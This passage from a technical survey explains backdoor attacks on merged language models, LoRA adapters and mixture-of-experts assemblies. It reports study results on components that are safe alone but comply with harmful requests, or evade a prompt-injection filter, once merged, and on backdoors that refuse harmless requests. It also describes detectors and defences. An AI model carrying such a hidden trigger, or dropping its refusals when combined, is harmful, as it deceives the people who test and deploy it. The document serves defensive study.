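A backdoor that survives dilution is complete in a single component, so anyone who guesses the trigger can find it before the merge. In a conditional attack, the fault exists only in the combination, so each component passes its tests with or without a trigger. If the fault also needs a trigger, researchers call it a merging-conditional backdoor.

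*From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the older kind of attack to sewage in beer and the conditional kind to Mentos in cola. Checking each ingredient in advance will reveal the sewage, but not that two harmless ingredients react when mixed.

### Why safety need not carry over to the whole

Suppose a chat model stops refusing harmful requests once its weights have moved more than 0.8 from the base model's in one particular direction. Two adapters each move them by 0.5 in that direction. With either adapter loaded alone, the model still refuses and correctly passes a safety test. With both loaded at full strength, the weights move by 1.0 and the model stops refusing.

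Testing each adapter separately misses this because the tests show only whether the model refuses, not how much of the safety margin the adapter has used up, so an adapter at 0.5 gets the same result as one at zero.

The coefficients matter too. If the assembler adds both adapters at 0.7 strength, the total is 0.7 and the model still refuses. A plain average gives 0.5, which is also safe. When only one direction is involved, an average is never more harmful than the more harmful of its two components.

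A real model has billions of weights, however, and the weight settings that keep it safe need not form one solid region. They might form something like a ring around an unsafe centre, so that two components on opposite sides would each be safe but their average, in the middle, would not. Fine-tunes of one base model tend to share a basin of low error on ordinary tasks, but a model can answer ordinary questions well without refusing harmful ones.

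### The number of combinations to test

A hub that hosts 50 adapters for the same base model can check each of them with 50 tests. The number of combinations is much larger:

$$\binom{50}{2} = \frac{50\cdot 49}{2} = 1{,}225 \text{ pairs}, \qquad \binom{50}{3} = \frac{50\cdot 49\cdot 48}{6} = 19{,}600 \text{ triples}.$$

*Colluding LoRA* (2026), which studies adapters that are unsafe only when combined, considers a collection of 10,000 adapters. Such a collection contains just under 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples. If each test took a minute, a thousand machines could test every pair in about five weeks, but testing every triple would take more than 300 years. Each new upload would add another 10,000 pairs. Assemblers can also combine the same parts with different coefficients and merging methods, and a fault may appear under only some of these.

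Someone assembling a model has an easier task because they have only one finished model to test. The rapid growth in possible combinations is a problem for hubs and anyone else who wants to certify components before knowing how people will combine them. A hub could concentrate on risky combinations, as *Colluding LoRA* recommends. It could start with components that an uploader tells people to use together, which would catch a careless attacker.

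### How much the attacker controls

Four published attacks differ in how many components the attacker has to supply and in whether the merged model needs a trigger. Wang and colleagues present MergeBackdoor. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present TrojanMerge in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*. Chen and colleagues present SMOKE, the only one of the four that works with a single malicious component. The table gives the share of test inputs on which each attack succeeded, with the trigger present if the attack uses one.

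| Attack | Published | Malicious components | Trigger needed | Components alone | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MergeBackdoor | August 2025 | Two | Yes | Level of random guessing | Nearly 100% |
| Colluding LoRA | March 2026 | Two adapters in the main tests | No | Often 0% | Up to 100% |
| TrojanMerge | April 2026 | Two | No | 3.1–29.0% | 71.9–85.4% |
| SMOKE | October 2026 | One | Yes | 0% | 85.8–95.8% |

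The percentages can't be compared directly because the studies used different models and measured success differently. In MergeBackdoor, an attack succeeds if the model gives the attacker's chosen label, while in the other three it succeeds if a chat model complies with a harmful request.

An attack without a trigger affects everyone who uses the merged model, and the attacker never has to send the model anything. But the assembler can expose the fault by sending the merged model a few dozen harmful requests. A trigger gives the attacker more control and also hides the fault from that test. TrojanMerge and Colluding LoRA therefore mainly threaten assemblers who rely on safety tests of the separate parts, while MergeBackdoor and SMOKE can also get past assemblers who run ordinary safety tests on the merged model.

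### Components made to collude

Wang and colleagues tested MergeBackdoor on image classifiers, BERT and larger language models, using 12 datasets. In the separate components, the trigger produced the attacker's label no more often than random guessing would, which is about 10% of the time in a task with ten classes. After merging, the trigger produced that label almost every time. Both before and after the merge, the models were about as accurate on clean inputs as normally trained models.

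The attack worked with plain averaging, Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE. Wang and colleagues varied the merging settings and found that the backdoor stayed strong wherever the merged model kept its normal performance. An assembler who adjusts the settings to get a good model is therefore unlikely to remove the backdoor by accident. The backdoor also worked when Wang and colleagues merged the malicious pair with clean models, so the attacker does not have to supply every model in the merge, although both halves of the backdoor must be present.

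TrojanMerge needs no trigger, and the evidence that its components look harmless is weaker. Li and colleagues modified two chat or instruction-following models from each of three families and merged each pair. They sent every model the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set, and measured the share that produced harmful answers.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
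| First source, original | 3.1% | 1.0% | 25.0% |
| First source, modified | 26.3% | 23.3% | 23.1% |
| Second source, original | 8.1% | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Second source, modified | 29.0% | 3.1% | 26.2% |
| Merge of the originals | 1.9% | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| Merge of the modified sources | 71.9% | 81.0% | 85.4% |

Merging the original models barely changed their safety, so the attack caused the jump in the last row. Li and colleagues describe it as a rise from 1.9% to 85.4%, but the first figure is for Llama 2 and the second is for Mistral, whose ordinary merge was already at 24.0%. The largest rise within one family was in Llama 3, from 3.1% to 81.0%.

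Li and colleagues also describe the modified sources as about as safe as the originals. That is true of both Mistral models and the second Llama 3 model, but the other three gave harmful answers 21 to 23 percentage points more often than their originals. Anyone who compared them with the originals would notice. A hub that only checked models against a fixed standard might not, since the unmodified Mistral models gave harmful answers about as often as these three did after modification.

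The Mistral sources looked safe, but they lost 14 to 16 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 5 to 10 for the other four. The least conspicuous of the six was the second Llama 3 model, whose harmful answers rose by 1.2 points and whose MMLU score fell from 65.0% to 59.7%. Only that model could pass fairly close inspection, and the attack needs two components.

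The figures for the merged models are also close to a best case for the attacker. Where a merging setting was not fixed in advance, Li and colleagues searched for the value that gave the most harmful answers. With TIES, this produced 88.1% on Llama 3, the highest rate in the study. Other settings weakened the attack considerably:

- Scaling down the combined change to 0.4 of its full strength reduced the rate on Llama 3 to 20.0%. The sharp increase came at around 0.6, much as the threshold in the toy example would suggest.
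- Splitting the weight 60:40 between the two Mistral sources left the rate at 84.8%, but a 90:10 split reduced it to 46.9%.
- Dropping 80% of the changes with DARE, which often costs a merge little ability, reduced the rate on Llama 3 to 14.2%, although Mistral's stayed above 63%.

Li and colleagues tried one merging method that takes safety into account when it sets the coefficients. It gave almost all the weight to one of the two sources. They count this as a success for the attack because the assembler no longer gets a balanced merge. But the merged model should be about as safe as the source that dominates it, and the assembler would see from such lopsided weights that something was wrong.

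The adapters in *Colluding LoRA* look much more like ones people would want to download. One makes a model write in Shakespearean style, the other improves its mathematics, and both work as advertised. Both stayed close to the base model's score on MMLU. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of the harmful requests when either adapter was loaded alone. With both loaded, it complied with all of them according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to a stricter one. Llama 3 8B reached 98.2%. Rates were lower on HarmBench, a harder set of harmful requests, probably because the attack's training data came from AdvBench.

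The fault is specific to this pair of adapters. Combining either one with an unrelated coding adapter did not trigger it. A hub that tested every upload with a few popular adapters would therefore miss the fault unless one of them was the other adapter in the pair.

The main experiments added both adapters at full strength. A map of how the model's tendency to refuse changes with the two adapters' coefficients suggests that the attack still works after small adjustments to them. The map is weaker evidence than a measured success rate, and it does not show whether the attack still works if an assembler averages the adapters, which halves both coefficients.

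Spreading the fault over more adapters hides it better, but the gains shrink quickly. A single adapter carrying the whole fault was openly unsafe. With two, the average success rate of the separate adapters fell to about the level of the base model. With three it fell slightly further, and a fourth added almost no benefit.

### One component among strangers' models

SMOKE does not depend on a malicious partner. The attacker uploads one component, and the other models in the merge can be entirely innocent.

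Chen and colleagues explain this geometrically. The safe region is the set of weight settings that make a model refuse harmful requests even when the trigger is present. The published component sits just inside this region, and the merge moves it across the boundary. In the toy example, this would be a component at 0.75, which crosses the boundary if somebody else's model adds more than 0.05.

The proof shows that a component can be safe alone but unsafe after merging if, at some point on the boundary of the safe region, some possible merge would push the model outwards. The component can be no further from the boundary than the distance the merge moves it, because otherwise the merged model would still be inside. The proof does not establish that a stranger's model will push the component outwards. A benign model might even pull it back towards safety, so the evidence that the attack works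 comes from experiments.

Chen and colleagues used three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. They merged the malicious component with one or two specialised models and sent the merged models 120 harmful requests kept out of the attack's training data. The component alone complied with none of the requests, with or without the trigger. With the trigger, the merged models complied with 85.8% to 95.8% of them, depending on the base model and the merging method.

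These rates count any answer without a typical refusal phrase. When a language model judged whether the answers were actually harmful, the range fell to 71.7–85.8%, still a large effect.

Hiding an ordinary merge-resistant backdoor did not work nearly as well. Chen and colleagues adapted Merge Hijacking to this task and added some safety training to suppress the backdoor in the component. On Llama, the backdoor still worked on 48.3% of requests before merging, so it was not properly hidden, and on at most 46.7% after merging. They also think normal fine-tuning is unlikely to put a model so close to the boundary by chance.

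### Detectors before and after the merge

Detectors have little to find in a dormant backdoor. Wang and colleagues report that even the best-informed detectors they tried failed to identify the MergeBackdoor components before merging. PEFTGuard, a classifier that checks an adapter's weights for signs of a backdoor, labelled both colluding adapters for Llama 3 benign, though its training data contained no attacks of this type.

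For SMOKE, Chen and colleagues ran the same detector, BEAT, before and after the merge. BEAT measures how much each request disturbs the model's response to a harmful probe. The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability, in per cent, that the detector assigns a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen request with the trigger than to a randomly chosen request without it. A detector that guesses scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%.

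| Base model | Clean base model | Uploaded component | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.2 | 50.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9 | 57.4 | 96.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 74.6 | 51.1 | 100.0 |

BEAT did little better than chance on the uploaded component, as expected, since the component refuses with or without the trigger. After the merge, the trigger does change the model's behaviour, and BEAT's score rises above 94% for all three models. A second detector, ConfGuard, detects runs of unusually confident output. On a scale that combines missed attacks and false alarms, it scored zero on every uploaded component and between 78% and 87% on the merged models.

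The scores for merged models support running a detector while the model is in use, so that it can flag the attacker's request when it arrives. They don't show that an assembler could find the backdoor by scanning a new merge. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT on 100 harmful requests that contained the trigger and 100 that did not, and an assembler who doesn't know the trigger has no requests containing it to test.

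Because the component sits near the boundary, defenders have another way to expose it. When Chen and colleagues stored the Llama component at 8-bit precision, it complied with 72.5% of harmful requests without the trigger and 91.7% with it. Rounding the weights was apparently enough to push the model out of the safe region. Quantised copies are common on hubs, so someone could discover the problem by accident. A hub could also quantise each upload and repeat its safety tests. This result comes from one component at one precision, though, and an attacker who expected the test might be able to prepare for it.

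Other small changes had mixed effects. Light fine-tuning on ordinary instructions left the Llama backdoor dormant. Fine-tuning the Qwen component on examples of refusals activated its backdoor, and the component then complied with 95.8% of triggered requests. Removing the smallest tenth of the Qwen component's weights before the merge prevented the backdoor from appearing in the merged model.

### How likely an assembler is to use the parts

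An attack that needs two components is harder to distribute because the same assembler has to pick both. Suppose that two of 50 adapters are harmful only in combination, and an assembler picks three of the 50 at random. Only 48 of the 19,600 possible triples contain both, so the chance of picking the pair is about 0.24%. The chance of picking one particular adapter is 6%, about 25 times as high. If a thousand assemblers chose this way, the pair would end up together in two or three models, which might be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are.

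People who assemble models don't choose components at random, and an attacker can exploit this. *Colluding LoRA* suggests that the attacker could present the adapters as a complementary set or use their description pages to recommend combining them. Such recommendations are normal on hubs, and someone might want both a style adapter and a mathematics adapter in the same merge. But the hub can then test the recommended combination, and a single test is enough to expose a pair that needs no trigger. The attacker could avoid this by uploading the two parts from separate accounts without linking them, but people would then be much less likely to combine them. Each additional colluding part reduces the odds further.

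Another difficulty for TrojanMerge is that its components are whole models with visibly reduced skills. Assemblers who choose components by benchmark score would tend to pass over a Mistral model that had lost 14 points on MMLU. All of its experiments merged exactly two models, both from the attacker, so they do not establish whether the attack works when a third, clean model takes part of the merging weight.

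SMOKE requires the least of the assembler, but its success still depends on the merging coefficient. In two-model merges on Qwen, the attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time at coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4. With equal-weight averaging, the success rate was 91.7% for two models, 87.5% for three, 16.7% for four, 4.2% for five and zero for six. The usual Task Arithmetic coefficient of 0.3 falls between the attacker's weight in the three-model average (0.33), where the attack mostly worked, and its weight in the four-model average (0.25), where it mostly failed.

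When Chen and colleagues added every Qwen component at full strength instead, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time with two to six models. But the merge of six complied with 24.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, and the merge of seven with 92.5%. They attributed this to interference between the models. An assembler who tested such a merge would probably discard it, so the attack is most dangerous in merges of two or three models, or of up to five if the assembler adds them at high coefficients.

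The SMOKE component, which is presented as a safety specialist, only partly works as one. Adding it to a merge of Llama-based coding and multilingual models raised the score on the HarmBench safety test from 73.8% to 83.3%. On AdvBench, however, Llama merges with the component complied with 8% to 18% of requests that lacked the trigger, compared with 2.5% for merges without it, so an assembler's impression would depend on which test they ran. The component also lowered the merged model's coding score from 78.3% to 71.6%, a loss that some assemblers would accept for better safety.

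## Trojaned LoRA adapters

A single adapter can carry a complete backdoor, although *Colluding LoRA* spread its fault over two. Attackers can also get an adapter into circulation more easily than a whole model. People have little reason to try a stranger's language model when large companies give theirs away. With an adapter, they still get the base model from a company they know, and the stranger supplies only a small file that adds a useful skill.

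Users try LoRA adapters casually, and many run everything on their own computers, where no provider monitors the output. People who combine several adapters rarely inspect any of them.

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack!*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in adapters for coding and mathematics. Poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, made up 1–2% of the training data. One backdoor made the model bring up Amazon when asked about OpenAI. Poisoning the coding adapter raised the share of such answers from 0% to 85% but barely changed its score on a programming test (19.8% clean, 19.4% poisoned).

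### One backdoor added to many adapters

Training a separate malicious adapter for every skill is slow, particularly in role-play, where users want a different adapter for each character. In a follow-up, *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then added it to existing useful adapters. In this scenario, the attacker downloads other people's adapters, adds the backdoor and uploads the results. Because the attacker does the merging, they now know the partner adapter and the coefficients.

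The experiments tested three backdoors: complying with harmful requests, insulting the user and refusing harmless requests. The useful adapters covered commonsense reasoning (eight tests), medical exam questions and programming. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first figure in each cell is the score on the useful task and the second is the attack success rate, both in per cent.

| How the attacker makes the adapter | Commonsense | Medicine | Programming |
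|---|---|---|---|
| Useful adapter, no attack | 87.5 / – | 65.0 / – | 43.7 / – |
| Train from scratch on useful and poisoned data | 87.4 / 99.7 | 64.9 / 99.6 | 16.9 / 100 |
| Train the useful adapter further on poisoned data | 41.3 / 99.8 | 23.6 / 99.7 | 10.6 / 99.9 |
| Add a backdoor in the same matrices as the useful adapter | 85.9 / 55.3 | 60.2 / 84.8 | 18.6 / 96.4 |
| Add a backdoor in the feed-forward parts only | 84.8 / 95.8 | 62.7 / 98.0 | 34.9 / 99.6 |

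Adding a feed-forward backdoor worked nearly as well as training from scratch and required no new training for each skill. On commonsense reasoning, most of the average drop in score came from one unusual adapter layout that changes only two of the four attention matrices. For the four common layouts, the task score fell by only about half a point. The base model alone scored 70.4%, so a user would still see a clear benefit from the infected adapter.

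The programming score fell much more, by a fifth on Llama and from 34.3% to 19.7% on Mistral-7B. Anyone who compared the adapter with the original would notice the drop. A role-play adapter that imitated a television character lost almost no performance, and its backdoor worked 96.4% of the time.

The results for harmful requests deserve less weight than those for the other two backdoors. In one group of merges, the insults and refusals fell to 1% while compliance with harmful requests stayed at 100%. The main tables list no rate for clean adapters, so the model may have complied with some of these requests even without the backdoor. Liu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

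### Which layers carried the backdoor

To locate the backdoor, Liu and colleagues deleted one group of matrices at a time from an adapter that changed both the attention and the feed-forward parts of the model. Deleting the feed-forward group cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while deleting any other group left it at 100%. The same pattern had been weaker in the 2024 experiments on Llama 2, where removing the feed-forward group reduced one backdoor's success rate from 92.5% to 35% and left the adapter's mathematics score intact.

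That simple step won't clean every adapter, because attention matrices can hold a backdoor too. Adapters with no feed-forward part reached 99.5–100% when trained from scratch on poisoned data. The backdoor seems to form in the feed-forward matrices when the adapter has them, and elsewhere when it doesn't.

A feed-forward backdoor can be detectable from the set of matrices an adapter changes. If the useful adapter changes only two attention matrices, adding the backdoor produces a combination that typically fewer than ten harmless adapters share, and a hub could reject it on that basis. Liu and colleagues evaded this check by adding the missing attention matrices, which gave the file one of the most common combinations. The results hardly changed, at 84.7% on the useful task and 95.8% for the backdoor.

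The coefficients mattered more. In a separate test, adding both adapters at full strength gave a success rate of 91.4%, and halving both coefficients reduced it to 66.6%. Raising the backdoor's coefficient to 1.5 while keeping the useful adapter at full strength also lowered the success rate, to 71.0%, and reduced the useful score to 70.6%.

The trojan in an infected adapter can also survive another merge. Liu and colleagues combined each infected adapter with one trained to make models safer, giving the infected adapter a weight of 0.6. The attack's success rate fell from 99.6% to 90.6% for the medical adapter and to 98.5% for the programming one.

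### Fitting a backdoor to somebody else's adapter

LoRATK adds the same general-purpose backdoor to every adapter. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead tailored the backdoor to a particular adapter. Their attack, CBA, needs the adapter's published weights and a description of its task, but not its original training data.

CBA first builds a substitute for the missing data. A language model generates inputs for the advertised task, and the adapter generates the answers. The method favours inputs that activate parts of the adapter that earlier inputs did not. The attacker then trains a heavily poisoned version, which has a strong backdoor but performs its ordinary task less well.

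The last step merges this version with the clean original. CBA estimates how much each of the adapter's intermediate values, one per unit of rank, contributes to the useful task. It keeps the clean weights where the contribution is large and uses the poisoned weights where it is small. The attacker can adjust this balance afterwards without retraining.

Chen, Sun and colleagues tried CBA on six public adapters, including ones for answering medical questions, chatting and turning questions into database queries. On four of them, it cut the false trigger rate by 50–70% compared with earlier attacks and had a similar success rate. A false trigger is an input that sets off the backdoor without containing the real trigger, so fewer false triggers give users fewer chances to discover the backdoor. LoRATK had false trigger rates of about 4% when the input contained only part of the trigger.

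Chen, Sun and colleagues argue that attackers need such a method because about 89% of the adapters they surveyed either came without their training data or used public datasets. But this figure combines two opposite situations, since an attacker can download the data when it is public.

An adapter with several skills is harder to poison, because training for one goal can undo progress on another. In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) balance the goals during training and reduce conflicts between the weight changes for each goal. When the trigger appears, the model begins its answer with words of agreement, which makes it more likely to comply. They report a 16.0% improvement in attack success over earlier adapter attacks and 16.5% better average performance on the useful tasks.

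### Image generators

Adapters are even more central to image generation, where people use them to add an art style or a particular object. Popular ones on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, get hundreds of thousands of downloads or more. People routinely combine them, and Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs* guide recommends doing so to blend styles.

*When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) aims for a trigger that looks like an ordinary request. In its example, an adapter draws a car when asked for "a car" and a cat when asked for "a cool car". Training on poisoned examples alone failed, with success rates of 5.4% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on the larger SDXL. The model represents the two phrases almost identically, and a low-rank change has trouble producing very different pictures from such similar inputs.

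The MasqLoRA attack also changes how the model reads the trigger phrase, moving its internal representation away from "car" and towards the attacker's subject, so that the image part of the model receives something close to a request for a cat. Success rates rose to 99.8% and 99.6%. On prompts without the trigger, the adapter scored 31.4 on a standard measure of how well the picture matches the text, compared with 32.4 for a clean adapter, both on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Poisoned examples made up 30% of the training data, far more than in the text experiments. These figures are for one adapter loaded on its own and don't cover blends with other adapters.

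### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) is the most detailed study of how these backdoors form. It examines an adapter used as a security filter, which labels each prompt as harmless or as a prompt injection. The backdoor makes the filter label an injection as harmless when the text begins with a citation of a particular RFC (one of the numbered documents that define internet standards), so anyone who knows the trigger can get past the filter.

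Lelle trained adapters for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 546 clean examples plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. Lelle trained three adapters for each number of poisoned examples in the range where the backdoor began to work.

| Poisoned examples | Mean attack success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (one adapter) | 1.7% | – |
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
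| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |

Twenty-three poisoned examples, about 4% of the training data, were enough to create a reliable backdoor. Mean accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout this range, so a normal test would not reveal the backdoor.

With 20 to 22 examples, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Lelle concludes that some injections make better poisoned examples than others. That is plausible, but the seed set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data as well as the choice of injections, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

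A larger model needed fewer poisoned examples. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 15 poisoned examples gave a mean success rate of 96.1%. With only five, success rates for the three adapters ranged from 3% to 58%.

Adapter rank also affected the backdoor's success rate. With 25 poisoned examples, the mean was 52.8% for rank-8 adapters and 100% for rank-32 adapters. Rank 16 also gave 100%, but that result came from a single adapter. The low rank made the backdoor less effective without hurting ordinary accuracy, which was about the same at all three ranks. Low rank is still a poor defence, because the attacker chooses the rank and could presumably add more poisoned examples to compensate.

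### Which other phrases set it off

Lelle expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number, and tested this by putting dozens of other phrases in front of the injections. The table shows how often each kind of phrase made the filter fail after training with 25 poisoned examples. The backdoor took hold in two of the three Llama adapters, and the Llama column gives the range for those two.

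| Phrase before the injection | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 22–27% |
| Other standards with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 23–27% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to respond to the token "RFC". Almost any RFC citation activated the backdoor, while citations of other standards in the same form mostly did not. This broad response developed gradually. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger activated the backdoor 53% of the time, and other RFC citations with a section number did so only 26% of the time.

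Llama instead learned from the same data to respond to the start of the trigger, the word "per". Phrases that started with those letters activated the backdoor 84–90% of the time, against 6–10% for all others. Even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked, because Llama's tokenizer splits that word after "per". "PER" in capitals hardly worked.

A second trigger on Qwen, longer and made of common English words, gave a third result. It worked 79% of the time on average, and close variants also worked, but no other kind of phrase worked more than 3% of the time. The paper's title therefore describes one of several patterns. Which words set off a backdoor besides the real trigger depends on both the trigger and the base model. This limits any detector that relies on a fixed list of test phrases, including one that Lelle built.

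Lelle also looked for the backdoor's position in the network. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 triggered inputs and, in four neighbouring layers at a time, replaced one matrix's output with the output from a clean adapter. Without replacement, the attack succeeded 73.3% of the time. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21, out of 28, reduced this to 3.3%. Replacing the output of one of the attention matrices never reduced it below 46.7%. The experiment compared only one poisoned adapter with one clean one and tested only one of the four attention matrices, but the result matches LoRATK's finding that the feed-forward parts matter most.

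### Adding products and adding factors

Because an adapter's change to a weight matrix is the product of two factors, $B$ and $A$, there are two ways to add a pair of adapters, and they give different models. Adding the products gives

$$\Delta W = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 .$$

Adding the factors first and multiplying afterwards gives

$$(B_1+B_2)(A_1+A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \underbrace{B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}_{\text{cross-terms}} .$$

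If each matrix is a single number, with $B_1=2$, $A_1=1$, $B_2=1$ and $A_2=3$, adding the products gives $2+3=5$. Adding the factors before multiplying gives $3\times 4=12$, and the extra 7 comes from the cross-terms $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$.

The result also depends on how each adapter's product is split between its two factors, which has no effect on the adapter alone. With $B_1=1$ and $A_1=2$, the first adapter's product is still 2, so it behaves as before, but adding the factors now gives $2\times 5=10$. Two files that give identical results in every test of the adapter alone can therefore produce different merged models.

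Both methods are in common use. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* recommends starting with the "cat" option, which places the factors side by side so that the result equals the sum of the products. The merged file grows with each adapter. The "linear" option adds the factors and requires adapters of equal rank. A third option adds the products and then compresses the sum to a chosen rank, which discards the weakest directions of change. TIES and DARE come in versions for factors and for products. Adding the factors is the default in another library, described in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*.

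For a backdoor, the first consequence of adding factors is extra dilution. AdapterHub's software scales the coefficients by default so that they add up to one. Two adapters with equal weight then give

$$\tfrac12(B_1+B_2)\cdot\tfrac12(A_1+A_2) = \tfrac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big).$$

Averaging the factors of two LoRA adapters separately leaves the backdoored adapter's own product at a quarter of its strength, whereas averaging the products leaves it at half. With five adapters, the fractions are 1/25 and 1/5. Software can avoid this extra weakening by applying the square root of the merging coefficient to each factor, but the cross-terms between adapters remain.

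The cross-terms are easier to understand if we think of $A$ as detecting features in the input and $B$ as producing the response. Suppose $A_1$ detects the trigger and $B_1$ produces the attacker's output, while $A_2$ detects a coding question and $B_2$ produces good code. The term $B_1A_2$ then produces the attacker's output in response to ordinary coding questions, and $B_2A_1$ produces code in response to the trigger. Real adapters don't separate these roles so neatly. Still, the example suggests that adding the adapters' factors together could make a backdoor fire without its trigger, which would help to expose it, or create noise that drowns out both the backdoor and the useful skill.

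That prediction still needs to be tested experimentally. Liu and colleagues used "cat" in LoRATK because it is exact, so their high success rates apply to merges that sum the adapters' products. Adding the factors instead would not always disrupt their attack, because cross-terms arise only in matrices that both adapters change. If the backdoor adapter changes only the feed-forward matrices and the useful adapter changes only the attention matrices, there are no cross-terms.

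### Mixtures of adapters

Instead of fixing the coefficients once, an assembler can keep the adapters separate and let a gating network set them for each input. For an input $x$, a layer then computes

$$h(x) = Wx + \sum_i g_i(x)\,B_iA_i\,x ,$$

where $g_i(x)$ is adapter $i$'s share, as in a mixture of experts. Some designs blend several adapters, and others pick only one.

A literature search found no study that attacks such a mixture directly. *BadMoE* (2025) and *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) cover backdoors in mixtures of full experts rather than adapters. The formula and the results on summed adapters still support some inferences.

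The layer adds up products, so there are no cross-terms. Dilution also offers less protection than in a merge. If the gating network picks a single adapter, that adapter runs at full strength, and any backdoor that works in the adapter alone should work just as well here. If the network blends two adapters equally, LoRATK's drop to 66.6% at half strength is a rough guide.

The attacker's main difficulty is getting the infected adapter selected. If a backdoor works on 96% of triggered inputs but the gating network selects the adapter for only half of them, the overall success rate is about 48%. An attacker who supplied a medical adapter could make selection more likely by putting the trigger in a medical question. Gating networks that select an adapter for each token are harder to predict, because one adapter may process the trigger and another the answer.

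A network that picks one adapter at a time would also prevent the fault caused by a colluding pair of adapters, because that fault occurs only when both are active. A network that blends adapters could activate both on some inputs and not on others, so a safety test would catch the fault only if its prompts happened to activate both.

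## Poisoned experts in assembled mixture-of-experts models

A gating network can choose between the feed-forward parts of whole models as well as between adapters. An expert's feed-forward weights are not diluted as they would be in a merge, so a poisoned expert's influence depends on the gating network, which controls how many tokens reach the expert and how much its output counts.

### How published models become experts

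*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) introduced the standard recipe, which trains copies of one base model separately, each on a different field, then combines them by keeping their feed-forward parts as experts and averaging the rest. The new gating networks start with random weights. Chamma and colleagues describe two ways to train the combined model. Training the whole model works best, but training only the gating networks needs far less computing power and performs slightly worse.

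In the original recipe, one team trains all the experts. Assemblers can instead download fine-tuned models and combine them into what the community calls FrankenMoEs. MergeKit, an open-source merging toolkit, can build these models. It can set the gating weights from example prompts that the assembler supplies for each expert, or initialize them randomly for later training.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a more formal arrangement for organisations that want to keep their data private. Each organisation trains a copy of the same 7-billion-weight public model on 50 billion tokens of its own data and contributes an expert. The finished model has eight experts and uses four for each token. Training the gating networks after assembly is optional. The experiments only simulated the private datasets, but in a real project the other participants could not inspect the data used to train an expert.

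Two methods from 2026 take opposite approaches to training. Fanì and Ersoy avoid training after assembly. Their method uses one expert per token by default and lets an assembler remove an expert exactly. If $\bar\theta$ is the average of the shared weights over $D$ models and $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ is the unwanted model's contribution, the average without it is

$$\bar\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{D\,\bar\theta - \theta_{\text{bad}}}{D-1}.$$

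The assembler then deletes the expert and recomputes the gating weights. This method requires a copy of the bad component and is no longer exact once anyone trains the assembled model further.

*DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the whole model on 500 billion tokens after assembly. It starts with four specialists in mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and cuts each one's feed-forward parts into two slices, giving eight small experts per layer. Each token can use at most one slice from each specialist.

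| Method | Copied into the experts | Averaged | Trained after assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upcycling from one checkpoint | The same feed-forward part, once per expert | Nothing | Usually the whole model |
| *Branch-Train-MiX* | Each model's feed-forward part | All other weights | Gating networks alone, or the whole model |
| Fanì and Ersoy | Each model's feed-forward part | All other weights | Nothing required |
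| Lou and colleagues | Slices of each model's feed-forward part | All other weights, including the base model's | The whole model |

### One source or several

Suppose an assembler upcycles a single checkpoint that contains a backdoor. At first, all the experts are identical, so it makes no difference which of them the gating network picks. If the shares $g_d(x)$ add up to one, the layer's output is

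$$\sum_d g_d(x)\,E(x) = E(x),$$

which is what the original checkpoint would have produced. The attention parts are unchanged too. The new model therefore starts out with the backdoor at full strength, and only later training can weaken it.

When a mixture is assembled from several models, a fault in one affects only that model's experts and its share of the averaged weights. That share is a quarter in a four-model mixture built by Branch-Train-MiX and a fifth in DivMoE, because DivMoE also includes the base model in the average.

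Assemblers have good reasons to use several sources. Lou and colleagues compared methods on a small Qwen model across 15 benchmarks. When they cut small experts from a single source and partly re-randomised them to make them differ, the model averaged 23.2%, hardly better than training from scratch (22.2%). A method that kept identical copies reached 51.1%, and DivMoE reached 55.6%. But more sources also give attackers more chances. If each published model independently had a 1% chance of being poisoned, a mixture of four would contain at least one poisoned expert 3.9% of the time. (Lou and colleagues avoided this risk by training all four specialists themselves.)

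### Why one bad expert may do little

The gating network may not select a poisoned expert, and if it does, the layer mixes that expert's output with other experts' outputs, which can weaken the attack.

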